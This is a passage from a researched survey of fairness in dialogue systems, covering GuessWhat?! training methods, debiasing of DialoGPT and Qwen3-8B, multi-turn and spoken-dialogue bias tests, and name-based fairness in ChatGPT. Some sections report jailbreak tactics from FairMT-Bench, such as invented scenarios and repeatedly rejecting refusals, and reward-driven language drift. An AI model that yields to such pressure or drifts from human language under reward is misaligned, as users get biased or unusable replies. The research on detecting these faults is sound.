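Sicilia and Alikhani predicted that more human-like dialogue would also be more equitable. To test this, they compared three ways of training a system to play a picture game that de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues introduced in *GuessWhat?!* (2016).

In the game, two players look at the same photograph. The answerer knows which object is the target, which may be a person. The questioner asks questions, which the answerer answers with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and then picks the target from a list of objects. A questioner who has learned that the target is a person might ask, "Is he holding the umbrella?" By using "he", the questioner assumes that the target is male, which may be wrong.

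More than 10,000 online workers played the 155,280 games in the collection, which cover 66,537 photographs and average about five questions each. The workers found the target in 84.6% of games and left 7% unfinished. They succeeded about 95% of the time when the photograph had three objects and about 70% when it had twenty.

The game suits the theory because success is easy to measure and both players can see the people they are discussing. Its data are also skewed, since players discuss men in about twice as many photographs as they discuss women. In the experiment, the dialogue system asks the questions, and a separate program trained on human answers replies.

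### Labels taken from the players' own words

Sicilia and Alikhani used the human players' words to decide which photographs exhibit the protected attribute. A photograph counts as female if every human dialogue about it contains at least one of nine words, such as "she", "woman" or "girls". It counts as male if every dialogue contains at least one of nine male words. They compare female photographs with all others, including photographs of men and buses, and do the same for male photographs. A system makes an error if it uses no female word for a female photograph, or uses one for any other photograph.

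This labelling makes the human players right by definition. If a player calls a woman "he" and nobody uses a female word, the photograph does not count as female, so the player has made no error. The human error rate is therefore zero for both groups, which satisfies accuracy parity. Giving each group half the total, with nothing else changed, would then produce an equitable goal. The human data therefore meet the second theorem's two conditions, context-awareness and context-preservation.

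The researchers chose the labels for this reason, so their experiment can test whether the prediction is correct when its conditions hold, but not whether real conversations meet those conditions.

Even here, the conditions hold only roughly. Suppose one player asks about "the woman" in a photograph, while another player, whose target in the same photograph is a bus, doesn't mention any people. The photograph does not count as female, so the first player's question counts as an error. The label also comes from the dialogue, which violates the theorem's independence assumption unless the context completely determines whether a player will use a female word.

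### How self-play changes a system's language

All three training methods use a questioner that Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) describe in *Beyond task success*. It has three neural networks. An encoder turns the photograph and the dialogue so far into 512 numbers. A question generator uses these numbers to write the next question, and a guesser uses them to score each candidate object and pick the one with the highest score.

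The questioner first learns from human games. The generator imitates people's questions while the guesser learns to find the target. The questioner then plays new games with the automatic answerer about randomly chosen objects, which is called self-play, and the encoder and guesser learn from them. Every fifth epoch, or pass through the training data, the generator trains on human games again. Shekhar and colleagues call this cooperative learning. With eight questions per game, it raised accuracy from 49.7% to 58.4%.

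During self-play, the questioner's mix of question types drifts away from people's, and each return to human games brings it closer. In their 2022 paper on LEATHER, Sicilia and Alikhani attribute this to the shared encoder. The generator learned to write questions from the numbers the encoder produced for human games. Self-play changes the encoder to help the guesser, so the encoder produces different numbers for the same photograph and dialogue. The generator's questions therefore change, even though it hasn't been trained to ask different ones.

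A system trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finding the target, was much less human-like. Its accuracy was similar, at 56.3%, but it repeated a question word for word in 96% of games, compared with 52% for cooperative learning. About 75% of its questions were about location, compared with 40% of people's. In one game it learned that the target was a doughnut at the top of the picture, asked four more times whether it was at the top, and then guessed wrong. The reward also doesn't discourage the system from calling a woman "he" if the guesser still picks her.

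Other researchers saw similar drift in dialogue agents. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe agents that gradually lose the grammar and meaning of human language when they are trained only to complete a task. According to *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), two programs that learn together can also develop conventions that people do not share.

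Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse the problem in current language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the correct answer. If training rewards only correct answers, it tries to increase the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

The sum covers every possible piece of reasoning, so the reward does not depend on the wording of $z$ as long as the model reaches the right answer. Sullivan and Koller prove that the model's distance from human language has no upper limit under this reward, whereas imitating a fixed set of examples imposes one. They also prove that any cap on this distance lowers the highest reward a model could reach. This second result applies to the best possible model, so a weaker one may still become more human-like and better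 at its task at the same time.

### Two ways to bring human dialogues back

The second training method is also called LEATHER, after the framework. During self-play, it has the encoder and guesser learn from human games as well as from the system's own. Let $O$ be the target, $\hat O$ the guess after the system's dialogue and $\hat O'$ the guess after a human dialogue. Training aims to minimise

$$\Pr(\hat O\ne O)+\Pr(\hat O'\ne O)$$

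Cooperative learning uses only the first term in this phase. The second term keeps the encoder suited to human dialogue, so the encoder should change less during self-play.

To measure the change, Sicilia and Alikhani grouped similar dialogues into clusters and compared the clusters before and after the encoder learned from self-play. Their measure, the discrete energy distance, equals the sum of the squared changes in each cluster's share of the dialogues. If two clusters went from 50% each to 70% and 30%, for example, the distance would be $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$. LEATHER reduced the average distance from 0.143 to 0.123. The share of its questions that two annotators judged irrelevant also moved closer to the share for people.

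The third method adds downsampling to LEATHER. It keeps equal numbers of human games about photographs that count as male and photographs that count as female, and discards the rest. This left less than a sixth of the human data for the self-play stage, although the questioner had already learned from all of it in the first stage. Because of the data-efficiency argument, Sicilia and Alikhani expected this method to do worse than LEATHER alone.

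### What the three methods achieved

The researchers measured equity on balanced sets of test photographs. Two human annotators checked whether the system used gendered words correctly and whether it left them out where they would have helped.

| Measure | Cooperative learning | LEATHER | LEATHER with downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target found | 55.9% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Games with a repeated question | 58.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% |
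| Different words, share of all words | 10.7% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Different questions, share of all questions | 14.3% | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| Parity gap, female | 52.6 points | 29.1 points | 35.8 points |
| Parity gap, male | 23.7 points | 14.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Test divergence, female | 28.8 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Test divergence, male | 33.5 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| Gendered words correct by human judgment, female | 52% | 68% | 66% |
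| Gendered words correct by human judgment, male | 72% | 64% | 66% |

Both versions of LEATHER found the target more often than cooperative learning did and had smaller parity gaps for both genders. They also scored better on most measures of human-likeness.

Human-judged correctness for men fell from 72% with cooperative learning to 64% with LEATHER, although Sicilia and Alikhani write that LEATHER improved on cooperative learning across all metrics. The game usually has about twice as many photographs of men as of women. With that mix, LEATHER's gain for women and its loss for men would cancel out, and both methods would be correct about 65% of the time.

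Downsampling did better than LEATHER on the male parity gap, found the target more often, repeated questions less often and scored slightly higher on human-judged correctness for men. It did worse on the other six measures, although the paper describes it as worse on everything except the male parity gap. The gap between the genders in human-judged correctness was 20 points with cooperative learning, 4 with LEATHER and zero with downsampling. These mixed results do not confirm that rebalancing is the worse option, even when it discards most of the data.

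The researchers suggest two reasons why downsampling did not reduce task success. Photographs of people contain plenty of other objects, and the system had mostly learned to recognise objects before the downsampling began.

### The errors behind the parity gaps

The table's figures are enough to calculate the two error rates behind each parity gap. If the human error rate is zero, as the labelling is meant to ensure, test divergence is the average of the system's two error rates and the parity gap is the difference between them. For cooperative learning and the female attribute, the rates average 28.8% and differ by 52.6 points, so they must be about 55% and 3%.

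| Method | Female attribute, higher and lower error rates | Male attribute, higher and lower error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative learning | 55% and 3% | 45% and 22% |
| LEATHER | 42% and 13% | 37% and 22% |
| LEATHER with downsampling | 47% and 11% | 32% and 30% |

For the female attribute, the higher rate almost certainly belongs to the photographs of women, because otherwise cooperative learning would have produced a questioner that used female words for more than half of the other photographs. With LEATHER, the questioner therefore omitted female words for 42% of the photographs of women, down from 55%, but used them for 13% of the other photographs, up from 3%. These additional errors account for more than 40% of the reduction in the gap. Some may be harmless, such as a question about a woman in the photograph whom not every human player mentioned.

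Downsampling had a similar effect on the male attribute. Compared with LEATHER alone, one error rate fell by 5 points and the other rose by 7, which almost closed the gap but slightly raised the average error. LEATHER therefore scores better than downsampling on test divergence for men, although LEATHER's parity gap is six times as large. For the female attribute, cooperative learning and downsampling have almost the same test divergence, although their parity gaps are 52.6 and 35.8 points.

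Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that test divergence may be useful for ranking methods by equity, because it correctly predicted every improvement from cooperative learning to LEATHER. The comparisons with downsampling suggest that it is more reliable as a measure of total error.

They also note that the parity gap never exceeded twice the test divergence, as their first theorem predicts. This result was guaranteed because the human error rate was zero and the difference between two error rates can't be larger than their sum.

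The experiment covers one game and one protected attribute, and most of the equity results come from a single training run. Each annotator judged 50 dialogues per method, so each percentage is based on at most 100 judgments, and the margin of error for a difference between two methods is at least 13 points. The 16-point gain for women may be more than chance, but the 8-point loss for men could easily be due to chance.

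The ranking on task success is uncertain too, because it depends on when training stops. The table gives results after the last epoch, but in the 2022 study, choosing the epoch with the best accuracy on separate validation data raised task success to 57.1% for cooperative learning and 58.4% for LEATHER. The researchers also give no equity results for the questioner before self-play, so it is unclear how much of the bias came from drift and how much from imitating the skewed data.

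The networks were small and performed far below humans. A later system in *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020) found 83.3% of new target objects, close to the human rate of 84.4%. Large language models learn from far more text, so they may have less difficulty with pronouns, and human data during self-play could affect them differently.

### Task success for different users

In GuessWhat?!, the person treated unfairly is the one in the photograph. A booking or customer-service system can also be unfair to its users, by completing tasks less often for some groups than for others.

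Su, Qian and colleagues (2023) found in *Step by Step to Fairness* that male words dominate most of the standard collections of task-oriented dialogue. They trained systems on two of these collections, swapped words for gender, age or race in users' requests, and compared how closely the replies matched reference replies. Most of the difference between groups arose when the system wrote its reply, not when it turned the request into a database search.

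Text overlap is a poor measure of task success, though. In one of their examples, the system fails both users. It recommends Charles Dennis Barton, Jr. to a user who asks for a female psychiatrist. When "female" becomes "male", it searches for a "male therapist" and finds nobody.

The best later evidence comes from real users. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people carried out shopping tasks, such as changing or returning an order, with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Each person did four of 18 tasks. A task counted as successful only if the shop's database ended up exactly right and the assistant gave all the required information. Most groups had about 40 people.

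| Age of US users | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The overall 11-point difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The assistant chose the right action but got its details wrong in 39% of tasks with speakers of African American English, compared with 25% for the other group. Users aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria succeeded 44% to 46% of the time, with no significant differences between countries.

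The cause of the gap is less clear. All the speakers of African American English were Black and all the speakers of standard English were white, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest group of African American English speakers had only 22 people. In a sample of 45 failed conversations, the researchers traced 62% of the failures to the user and 24% to the assistant. Some users may have misunderstood the test instructions or followed only part of them, but an assistant that checked unclear requests might have prevented some of these failures.

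Developers often test assistants with language models that play the user, and such a test could easily miss this gap. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which simulated users succeeded 50% of the time on average. Real speakers of standard English succeeded at almost the same rate, but speakers of African American English succeeded about 11 percentage points less often than the simulated users.

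Success can also depend on how much time users are willing to spend. In *Spoken Dialogue System for Medical Prescription Acquisition on Smartphone* (2023), men completed 76% of tasks and women 80%. Success rose with age, from 74% among users aged 18–28 to 87% among those 60 and over, but the oldest group took about 64 seconds per dialogue, compared with 37 for the youngest. Younger users became frustrated and gave up sooner.

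The user's language can matter even more. Voice agents in *τ-Multilingual* (2026) completed tasks 18.8 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, and 9.5 points less often in Mandarin. The differences for Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were not significant. In Korean, text systems succeeded 82.0% of the time and voice systems 40.9%. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from spoken interaction, but the text and voice systems also used different models.

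*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of wording from that of the user by giving email and office assistants the same requests in different forms. A program rewrote each request with grammatical features of four varieties of English. With the original wording, gpt-5.6-terra completed 52.7% of conversations on one benchmark. Features of Indian English lowered this by 14.7 points and those of Singapore English by 8.7, while those of Black South African English made no difference. On an easier benchmark, where the original success rate was 90.7%, only Singapore English had a significant effect, lowering the rate by 7.0 points. Because the requests were otherwise the same, users' mistakes can't explain these losses. But the researchers describe the rewritten requests as synthetic stress tests, so real speakers may fare better or worse.

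Style sometimes mattered more than dialect. On the harder benchmark, hinting at a request instead of stating it lowered scores by 22.4 points, and formal wording lowered them by 13.9. In both cases, the assistants mainly left out necessary actions and did not take more wrong ones.

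## Fine-tuning pretrained models against stereotypes and measuring what they lose

Sicilia and Alikhani trained small networks for a single game. Most developers now fine-tune an existing language model to correct particular faults. The extra training can damage other abilities, such as keeping track of a booking or solving a maths problem. Researchers therefore need to measure bias and ability before and after fine-tuning.

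In *RedditBias*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) made some of the earliest measurements of this kind, using a small version of DialoGPT, the chatbot that Zhao and colleagues later tested on several groups at once. DialoGPT was trained on 147 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies, from which its developers had removed many offensive phrases.

### Stereotypes from real comments

The researchers listed stereotypes about Jews, Muslims, Black people, women and LGBTQ people, then searched Reddit for comments that contained both a name for the group and a word from the stereotype, such as "Jews" and "greedy". Three annotators read 11,873 comments and judged 8,078 of them biased. They also judged a short extract around the group's name, because an extract can express a stereotype that the full comment rejects. This gave 6,872 biased extracts for training and testing.

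The bias test swaps the group in each test phrase for a dominant one, so that "everyone knows jews are greedy" becomes a claim about Christians. It then compares DialoGPT's perplexity on the two versions. Perplexity is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. A t-test checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain, and a negative t means that the stereotyped originals have the lower perplexity on average. This counterfactual test measures the probability the model assigns to given sentences and doesn't examine the replies it writes to people.

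DialoGPT had a statistically significant bias only against Jews and Muslims. The result for women was in the stereotypical direction but could be due to chance, and the results for Black and LGBTQ people leaned slightly the other way. Barikeri and colleagues think the developers' filter removed much of the racist and homophobic language, which tends to be openly offensive, but missed religious stereotypes in milder words.

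Some swaps produce ungrammatical sentences. For example, the list pairs "gays" with "straight", and a model can give "straight are" a low probability just because of the grammar. This would make the test more likely to find a bias against gay people, so the absence of one is fairly convincing.

### Four ways to retrain DialoGPT

The researchers retrained DialoGPT with four methods, separately for each kind of bias. Three of them add a penalty $L_{\text{D}}$ to the ordinary training loss $L_{\text{LM}}$:

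$$L=\lambda_{\text{LM}}L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_{\text{D}}L_{\text{D}}$$

The two weights $\lambda$ control how much each part counts.

- **Language model debiasing** applies wherever a group's name occurs in the training text. It penalises the average of $|\log(\hat y_1/\hat y_2)|$ over pairs of names, where $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are the probabilities the model gives them at that point. If "Muslim" is three times as likely as "Christian", the penalty for that pair is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. It is zero if the two are equally likely.
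- **Attribute distance debiasing** is the two-group original of the cosine penalty that Zhao and colleagues extended. It applies wherever a stereotypical word such as "dangerous" occurs.
- **Hard debiasing** looks for the directions in which the representations of paired names differ, such as the direction from "Christian" to "Muslim". It then penalises any part of a stereotypical word that lies along them. With $a$ as the word's representation and $b_1,\dots,b_k$ as the main directions, the penalty is $\sum_j |b_j\langle a,b_j\rangle|$. For example, if the only direction is $(1,0)$ and "dangerous" is $(0.4,0.7)$, the penalty is 0.4, and training pushes the word towards $(0,0.7)$.
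- **CDA** adds a copy of each biased phrase with the dominant group in place of the other.

Only hard debiasing and CDA removed both religious biases. CDA did so by training the model on the claim that Muslims are dangerous and on the same claim about Christians. This can make insults about the two groups equally common without making them rarer overall.

Retraining could also create a bias. DialoGPT had shown no significant bias against three of the groups. For these groups, all four methods tended to make the stereotype more likely for the dominant group, in a few cases significantly. For instance, "criminal" became associated with "caucasian". Debiasing a model as a precaution, without first measuring its bias, may therefore make it less fair.

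### What the retraining cost

Barikeri and colleagues measured each retrained model's ability by training it further on two dialogue tasks. In one, state tracking, the model reads a conversation with a booking system and decides whether the user has asked for each possible detail, such as a hotel in the north. The F1 score falls if the model misses details or adds wrong ones.

| Method | Significant religious bias left | F1 after retraining on stereotypes of Jews | Muslims | Black people | Women | LGBTQ people |
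|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Jews and Muslims | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Language model debiasing | Jews | 94.0% | 94.5% | 68.7% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Attribute distance debiasing | Muslims | 94.6% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 68.8% | 94.6% |
| Hard debiasing | None | 94.2% | 88.1% | 94.4% | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| CDA | None | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

The researchers conclude that hard debiasing and CDA both reduce bias and preserve ability. However, the model lost 6 points when hard debiasing removed the bias against Muslims, one of the two biases that needed removing. Only CDA removed both biases without a loss.

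The two lowest scores look like failed training runs. Those models were only 52% and 53% accurate, and a model that answered "yes" to every question and was right 52.4% of the time would have an F1 of 68.8%. They had probably stopped distinguishing between details. The drop to 52.4% accuracy that Zhao and colleagues found with attribute distance debiasing for age may have the same cause.

The other task was to write a reply to a Reddit conversation. The original model scored 1.58 out of 100 on BLEU-4, a version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to four words, and the retrained models scored about the same. Because the original score was so low, the test could hardly detect a loss.

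The further training may also have repaired some of the damage from debiasing. Language model debiasing drastically increased DialoGPT's perplexity on ordinary Reddit text, yet most of its scores on the two tasks barely changed. The researchers measured bias before the task training and ability after it. Task training might have brought some of the bias back, so it is unclear whether any one model was both unbiased and good at its task.

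### Training a model to correct its own reasoning

Current models have many more abilities to lose, including reasoning in writing before they answer. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Alibaba model with almost 70 times as many parameters as the small DialoGPT. They wanted it to detect a stereotype in its own reasoning and revise that reasoning.

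They started from the finding that several models became less accurate when forced to begin with a biased step, such as the claim that chief executives need to be dominant. The models wrote "Wait" or "But" afterwards in 12% to 33% of cases, but usually still reached the biased conclusion. Asking a model to review its finished answer was no better, and lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tests from 77.5 to 64.0.

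The training data come from BBQ, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. A question of this kind might mention a man and a woman who work at a hospital and ask which of them is the nurse. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is that one can't tell.

**Learning to answer and to correct.** For 10,000 BBQ questions, GPT-4o wrote fair reasoning and an answer, $y^+$, while Qwen3-8B without safety instructions supplied a biased version, $y^-$. With $x$ as the question, $t$ as an instruction to remove bias and $\pi$ as the model's probability for a text, the loss for each question is

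$$L_{\text{SC}}=-\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^+\mid x,y^-,t)$$

The first term trains the model to give a fair answer immediately, and the second trains it to give the fair answer after seeing a biased one.

**Preferring the fair continuation.** The researchers then cut each piece of reasoning at a random step $i$ and gave it two endings, one fair and one biased. The training compares only the endings, using the margin

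$$r=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+_{\ge i}\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_{\ge i}\mid x,y_{<i})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-_{\ge i}\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_{\ge i}\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy of the model and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training makes the fair ending four times as likely as in the reference model and the biased one half as likely, $r$ is $0.1\times\ln 8$, or about 0.21. The shared beginning does not affect the margin, so sound early steps escape the penalty. When the researchers compared whole responses instead, the average score fell from 80.8 to 78.5.

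A further term encourages equal margins across the $B$ questions that the model trains on at one time. It uses Jain's index, a measure from network engineering:

$$J=\frac{(\sum_j r_j)^2}{B\sum_j r_j^2}$$

Four equal margins give an index of 1, while one positive margin and three zeros give 0.25. The complete loss is

$$L=L_{\text{SC}}+\alpha\big(-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(r)]-\lambda\log J\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a margin into a number between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Feng and colleagues call the last term a fairness regularizer, but it equalises progress between training questions and takes no account of demographic groups. Its purpose is to stop the model from improving only on easy questions.

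Finally, the model learned from its own corrections on 5,000 questions without labelled answers. For each question, it started with a biased response and revised it three times. If all three revisions reached the same conclusion, the last one became the preferred response and the original became the rejected one. This filter saves annotation but checks only consistency, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer also passes. The researchers ran two rounds of this process. Without the filter, scores got worse with each round.

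### Fairness and reasoning scores

The next table gives the scores out of 100, where higher is better. "Reviewed" means the model had to check and correct its first answer.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Self-Debias | Qwen3-8B, reviewed | Self-Debias, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, stereotypes | 95.2 | 97.0 | 91.0 | 97.1 |
| UnQover, stereotypes in ambiguous questions | 97.3 | 99.5 | 95.4 | 99.5 |
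| CEB-Adult, income | 63.1 | 67.1 | 37.1 | 68.1 |
| CEB-Credit, loan approval | 52.2 | 65.8 | 33.2 | 65.8 |
| CEB-Jigsaw, toxic comments | 72.4 | 72.1 | 20.6 | 71.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, stereotyped sentences | 68.8 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, school-level reasoning | 83.7 | 93.1 | 81.7 | 93.0 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 87.2 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 89.5 |
| Average | 77.5 | 81.7 | 64.0 | 82.1 |

Self-Debias did not reduce reasoning ability on either test, and it improved five of the six fairness scores. Three other models of similar size had lower averages, ranging from 52.3 to 77.4. Adding an external method to the trained model did not help. For example, BiasFilter, which filters biased text out of responses, lowered the average to 78.6.

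The gain in the average score is a poor guide to the gain in fairness, though. About two-thirds of it comes from two tests, one on loans and one on school-level reasoning (ARC-Challenge). A control model trained only to answer BBQ questions as GPT-4o did, with no examples of correction, also improved on ARC-Challenge, from 83.7 to 89.6, but its scores on the two sets of stereotype questions fell. Much of the improvement in reasoning may therefore come from imitating a stronger model on multiple-choice questions.

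The same control shows that the correction examples matter. When the control model was asked to review its answers, its average fell from 78.3 to 44.2, while the average of a model that had also learned from corrections rose from 80.6 to 80.9. Most of the total gain came from this first stage, and everything after it added 1.1 points.

On 1,000 BBQ questions without forced bias, errors fell from 89 to 26. The share of these errors with stereotyped reasoning fell from 29.2% to 23.1%, or from about 26 errors to 6. The training questions also came from BBQ, so improvement on the other tests is better evidence that the method generalises.

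Feng and colleagues present a second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, as confirmation. However, the Llama model's published scores after training match Qwen3-8B's to the decimal on nearly every test. This is very unlikely for two different models and may be a mistake in the table, so only the Qwen3-8B results are reliable.

All the training data are questions with fixed answers. None of the eight tests is a conversation or compares how the model treats different users. A model that correctly declines to guess which person is the nurse might still talk differently about the man and the woman after several turns.

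### Bias over several turns

In *FairMT-Bench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that respond fairly to one message still do so in a longer conversation. They built 10,195 conversations, each with five user messages, from existing collections of biased text, including RedditBias. GPT-4 judged whether the model's final reply was biased. The table describes the six tasks and gives the lowest and highest rates of biased replies among six models in the conversations about stereotypes.

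| Task | What the user does | Biased final replies |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered questions | Spreads parts of a stereotype over several messages | 2.0%–20.6% |
| Anaphora ellipsis | Names a group early on and later calls it "they" | 4.1%–32.5% |
| Jailbreak tips | Uses deception or an invented scenario | 3.6%–28.9% |
| Interference from misinformation | Has the model rephrase biased claims, then asks about them | 13.1%–58.1% |
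| Negative feedback | Repeatedly rejects the model's refusal | 2.8%–32.7% |
| Fixed format | Asks harmless questions in one format, then a biased one | 5.1%–26.5% |

No model did well on everything. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had the lowest rate for scattered questions and the highest when the user replaced the group's name with "they". Fan and colleagues suspect that some models react mainly to offensive keywords, while others understand the context better but follow instructions too readily.

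They also sent each final message by itself to measure the effect of the conversation. Five of the six models gave more biased replies when given the full conversation, typically by 5 to 10 percentage points for stereotypes and about 10 for toxic content.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much bias accumulates. If the final message asks whether "they" are more likely to be terrorists, a model that sees only this message doesn't know which group the user means, so it can hardly repeat a stereotype about Muslims. The increases were largest for the tasks using scattered questions, "they" and jailbreaks, in which the final message often relies on earlier ones. For the other three tasks, the rates were about the same or slightly lower in the full conversation. Bias also rose from turn to turn, but the later messages were often more leading. The results still show that testing single messages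 misses some biased replies.

The researchers also selected about 1,000 conversations on which the six models had done worst and gave them to 15 models. The rates of biased replies ranged from 25% for Gemma 2 27B to 83% for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4 at 57%. These rates are a poor guide to current assistants, because they are high partly as a result of the selection and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

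### Weakening neurons as the conversation goes on

In *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) report that bias corrections designed for single replies lose their effect over a conversation. Bias returns through the dialogue history because the model responds to its own earlier replies as well as to the user. Their method adjusts the model's internal activity at each turn without changing its parameters.

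The remedy targets neurons, units in the network that each output a number. GPT-3.5, with Claude as a second judge, first rates replies for bias. The researchers trace the ratings back to the neurons that contributed most, and distinguish effects of the current turn from those carried over from earlier ones. During a conversation, they multiply the output of these neurons by a gate between 0 and 1:

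$$g=\sigma(\alpha S_t+\beta C_t)$$

$S_t$ is the bias at turn $t$, $C_t$ estimates how far bias has persisted across turns, and their weights are 1.0 and 0.8. The researchers' explanation makes clear that the neurons should contribute less when bias is high and recover when it is low, but the published formula does the reverse. The gate is 0.5 with no bias and rises to 0.86 when both scores are 1, so more of the neurons' output gets through. The researchers' program may include a step that the formula omits.

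On FairMT-Bench, masking reduced Mistral 7B's rate of biased replies in five of the six tasks. The rate fell from 67.0% to 19.1% after negative feedback and from 35.8% to 8.5% in the fixed format, but rose from 22.5% to 29.4% with jailbreaks. Masking lowered the average over the six tasks from about 44% to 23%, while switching off the neurons permanently lowered it to 33%. Without masking, Mistral's average was about twice as high as the one Fan and colleagues found for a later version of the model. The difference may come partly from the judge, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

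Permanent removal also damaged quality much more, scoring 0.61 for knowledge and 0.65 for coherence, compared with 0.93 and 0.90 for masking. Nadeem and colleagues argue that the same neurons also carry useful facts and meaning. Gating and masking add about 1.3 milliseconds to a turn that otherwise takes 28, excluding the earlier work of rating replies and tracing neurons.

The evidence that bias returns is less detailed. With a fixed mask, the researchers saw bias fall in early turns and re-emerge later, along with more refusals and changes of topic. Their table for this comparison covers only reply quality, so it is unclear how much bias returned. Bias also grew over the conversation with their own method, but more slowly.

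### When the user's voice is the cue

Spoken conversation adds another difficulty, because a voice can suggest the user's age, gender or origin even if the user never mentions them. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairDialogue, a collection of about 7,200 synthetic recordings that repeat the same requests in different voices. In one scenario, a speaker describes their experience and asks whether they are suitable for a job.

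For yes-or-no decisions, the study averages the absolute difference between groups over all requests. With two groups, this equals the share of requests for which the decision changes with the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni's decision changed between young and elderly voices for about 20% of requests, and between male and female voices for 17%. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 12% and 11%. Some of these changes may come from quirks of the recordings unrelated to age or gender.

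Wu and colleagues then looked at requests that had received the same negative answer in every voice, so a test of single replies would show no bias. The user objected over up to four more turns, and the researchers counted how often the model changed its answer.

| Model | Young man's voice | Young woman's voice | Elderly man's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71% | 69% | 88% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 91% | 84% | 95% |

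When users persisted, both models reversed their refusals most often for elderly men and least often for young women. A reversal isn't necessarily better, since the refusal may have been right. But if persistence changes the decision more often for some users than for others, the system treats them unequally even though its first answers were identical. The study does not test a remedy, and a method such as Self-Debias would need a test like this before anyone could conclude that it makes a model treat users equally in conversation.

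### Correcting words during generation

Developers who use a model through a commercial service usually can't retrain it or change its neurons. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, corrects the text as the model writes it. GPT-4o-mini acts as a judge and scores each proposed word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency. Raheem compared three methods:

- Best-of-N collects several candidate words and keeps the one with the highest score.
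- Critique and revise has the judge explain what is wrong with a word, and the model then proposes another.
- Self-audit has the model check its own word against eight written principles.

The fairness scores below come from 100 English sentences, each missing one word. The drawbacks were measured on passages that GPT-4o-mini wrote freely. A "pass" means one run of a model.

| Method | Fairness, GPT-4o-mini | Fairness, Llama 3.2 3B | Writer's passes per word | Judge's passes per word |
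|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.52 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Best-of-N | 0.57 | 0.52 | 3.00 | 1.65 |
| Critique and revise | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Self-audit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 2.65 | 1.40 |

Critique and revise worked best but roughly doubled the computation. Best-of-N failed with the small models because their candidates were nearly identical. Filling in one word did not make the text less fluent, but correcting every word in a 20-word passage made the small models' text less fluent. Llama's fluency score fell as low as 0.14 with Best-of-N. GPT-4o-mini's fluency score stayed above 0.78, while its fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65.

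To save computation, Raheem added a quick check that sends only suspicious words for correction. It flagged 13% of GPT-4o-mini's words but 95.5% of those from Gemma 3, another small model. The check reduced the judge's share of the computation, but because it needs a pass for every word, it raised the total for critique and revise from 2.23 passes per word to 2.72 even for GPT-4o-mini.

The fairness scores are much weaker evidence than those for Self-Debias. The same judge guides the corrections and scores the result, no human rated the text, and there were only ten prompts for longer passages. One prompt describes nurses looking to a new lead surgeon. The judge gave a continuation with "him" a fairness score of 0.30 and gave most of those with "her" 1.00. A model could score 1.00 on this prompt by making every surgeon a woman, which would be as far from parity as making every surgeon a man.

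## ChatGPT and the user's name

Few of the methods so far deal with fairness to the person using the system, and most of the test sentences came from researchers or social media. Eloundou and colleagues were able to use real requests to ChatGPT. They call fair treatment of the user first-person fairness, as opposed to third-person fairness, which is fair treatment of someone a system ranks or judges, such as a loan applicant. Their study covers one part of first-person fairness, namely whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently when the user has a different name.

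Many earlier bias tests of language models concerned decisions about third parties. The researchers checked whether these could stand in for tests on ordinary chats by mixing 18,900 artificial prompts about such decisions with the same number of real chat requests. A program sorted the prompts into two clusters by meaning, and the clusters matched the two kinds of prompt at least 99.7% of the time. Evidently, people seldom ask ChatGPT for the kind of decision those tests examine. This is a good reason to test chats separately, though it doesn't prove that a model's biases differ between such decisions and ordinary chats.

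### Real requests under different names

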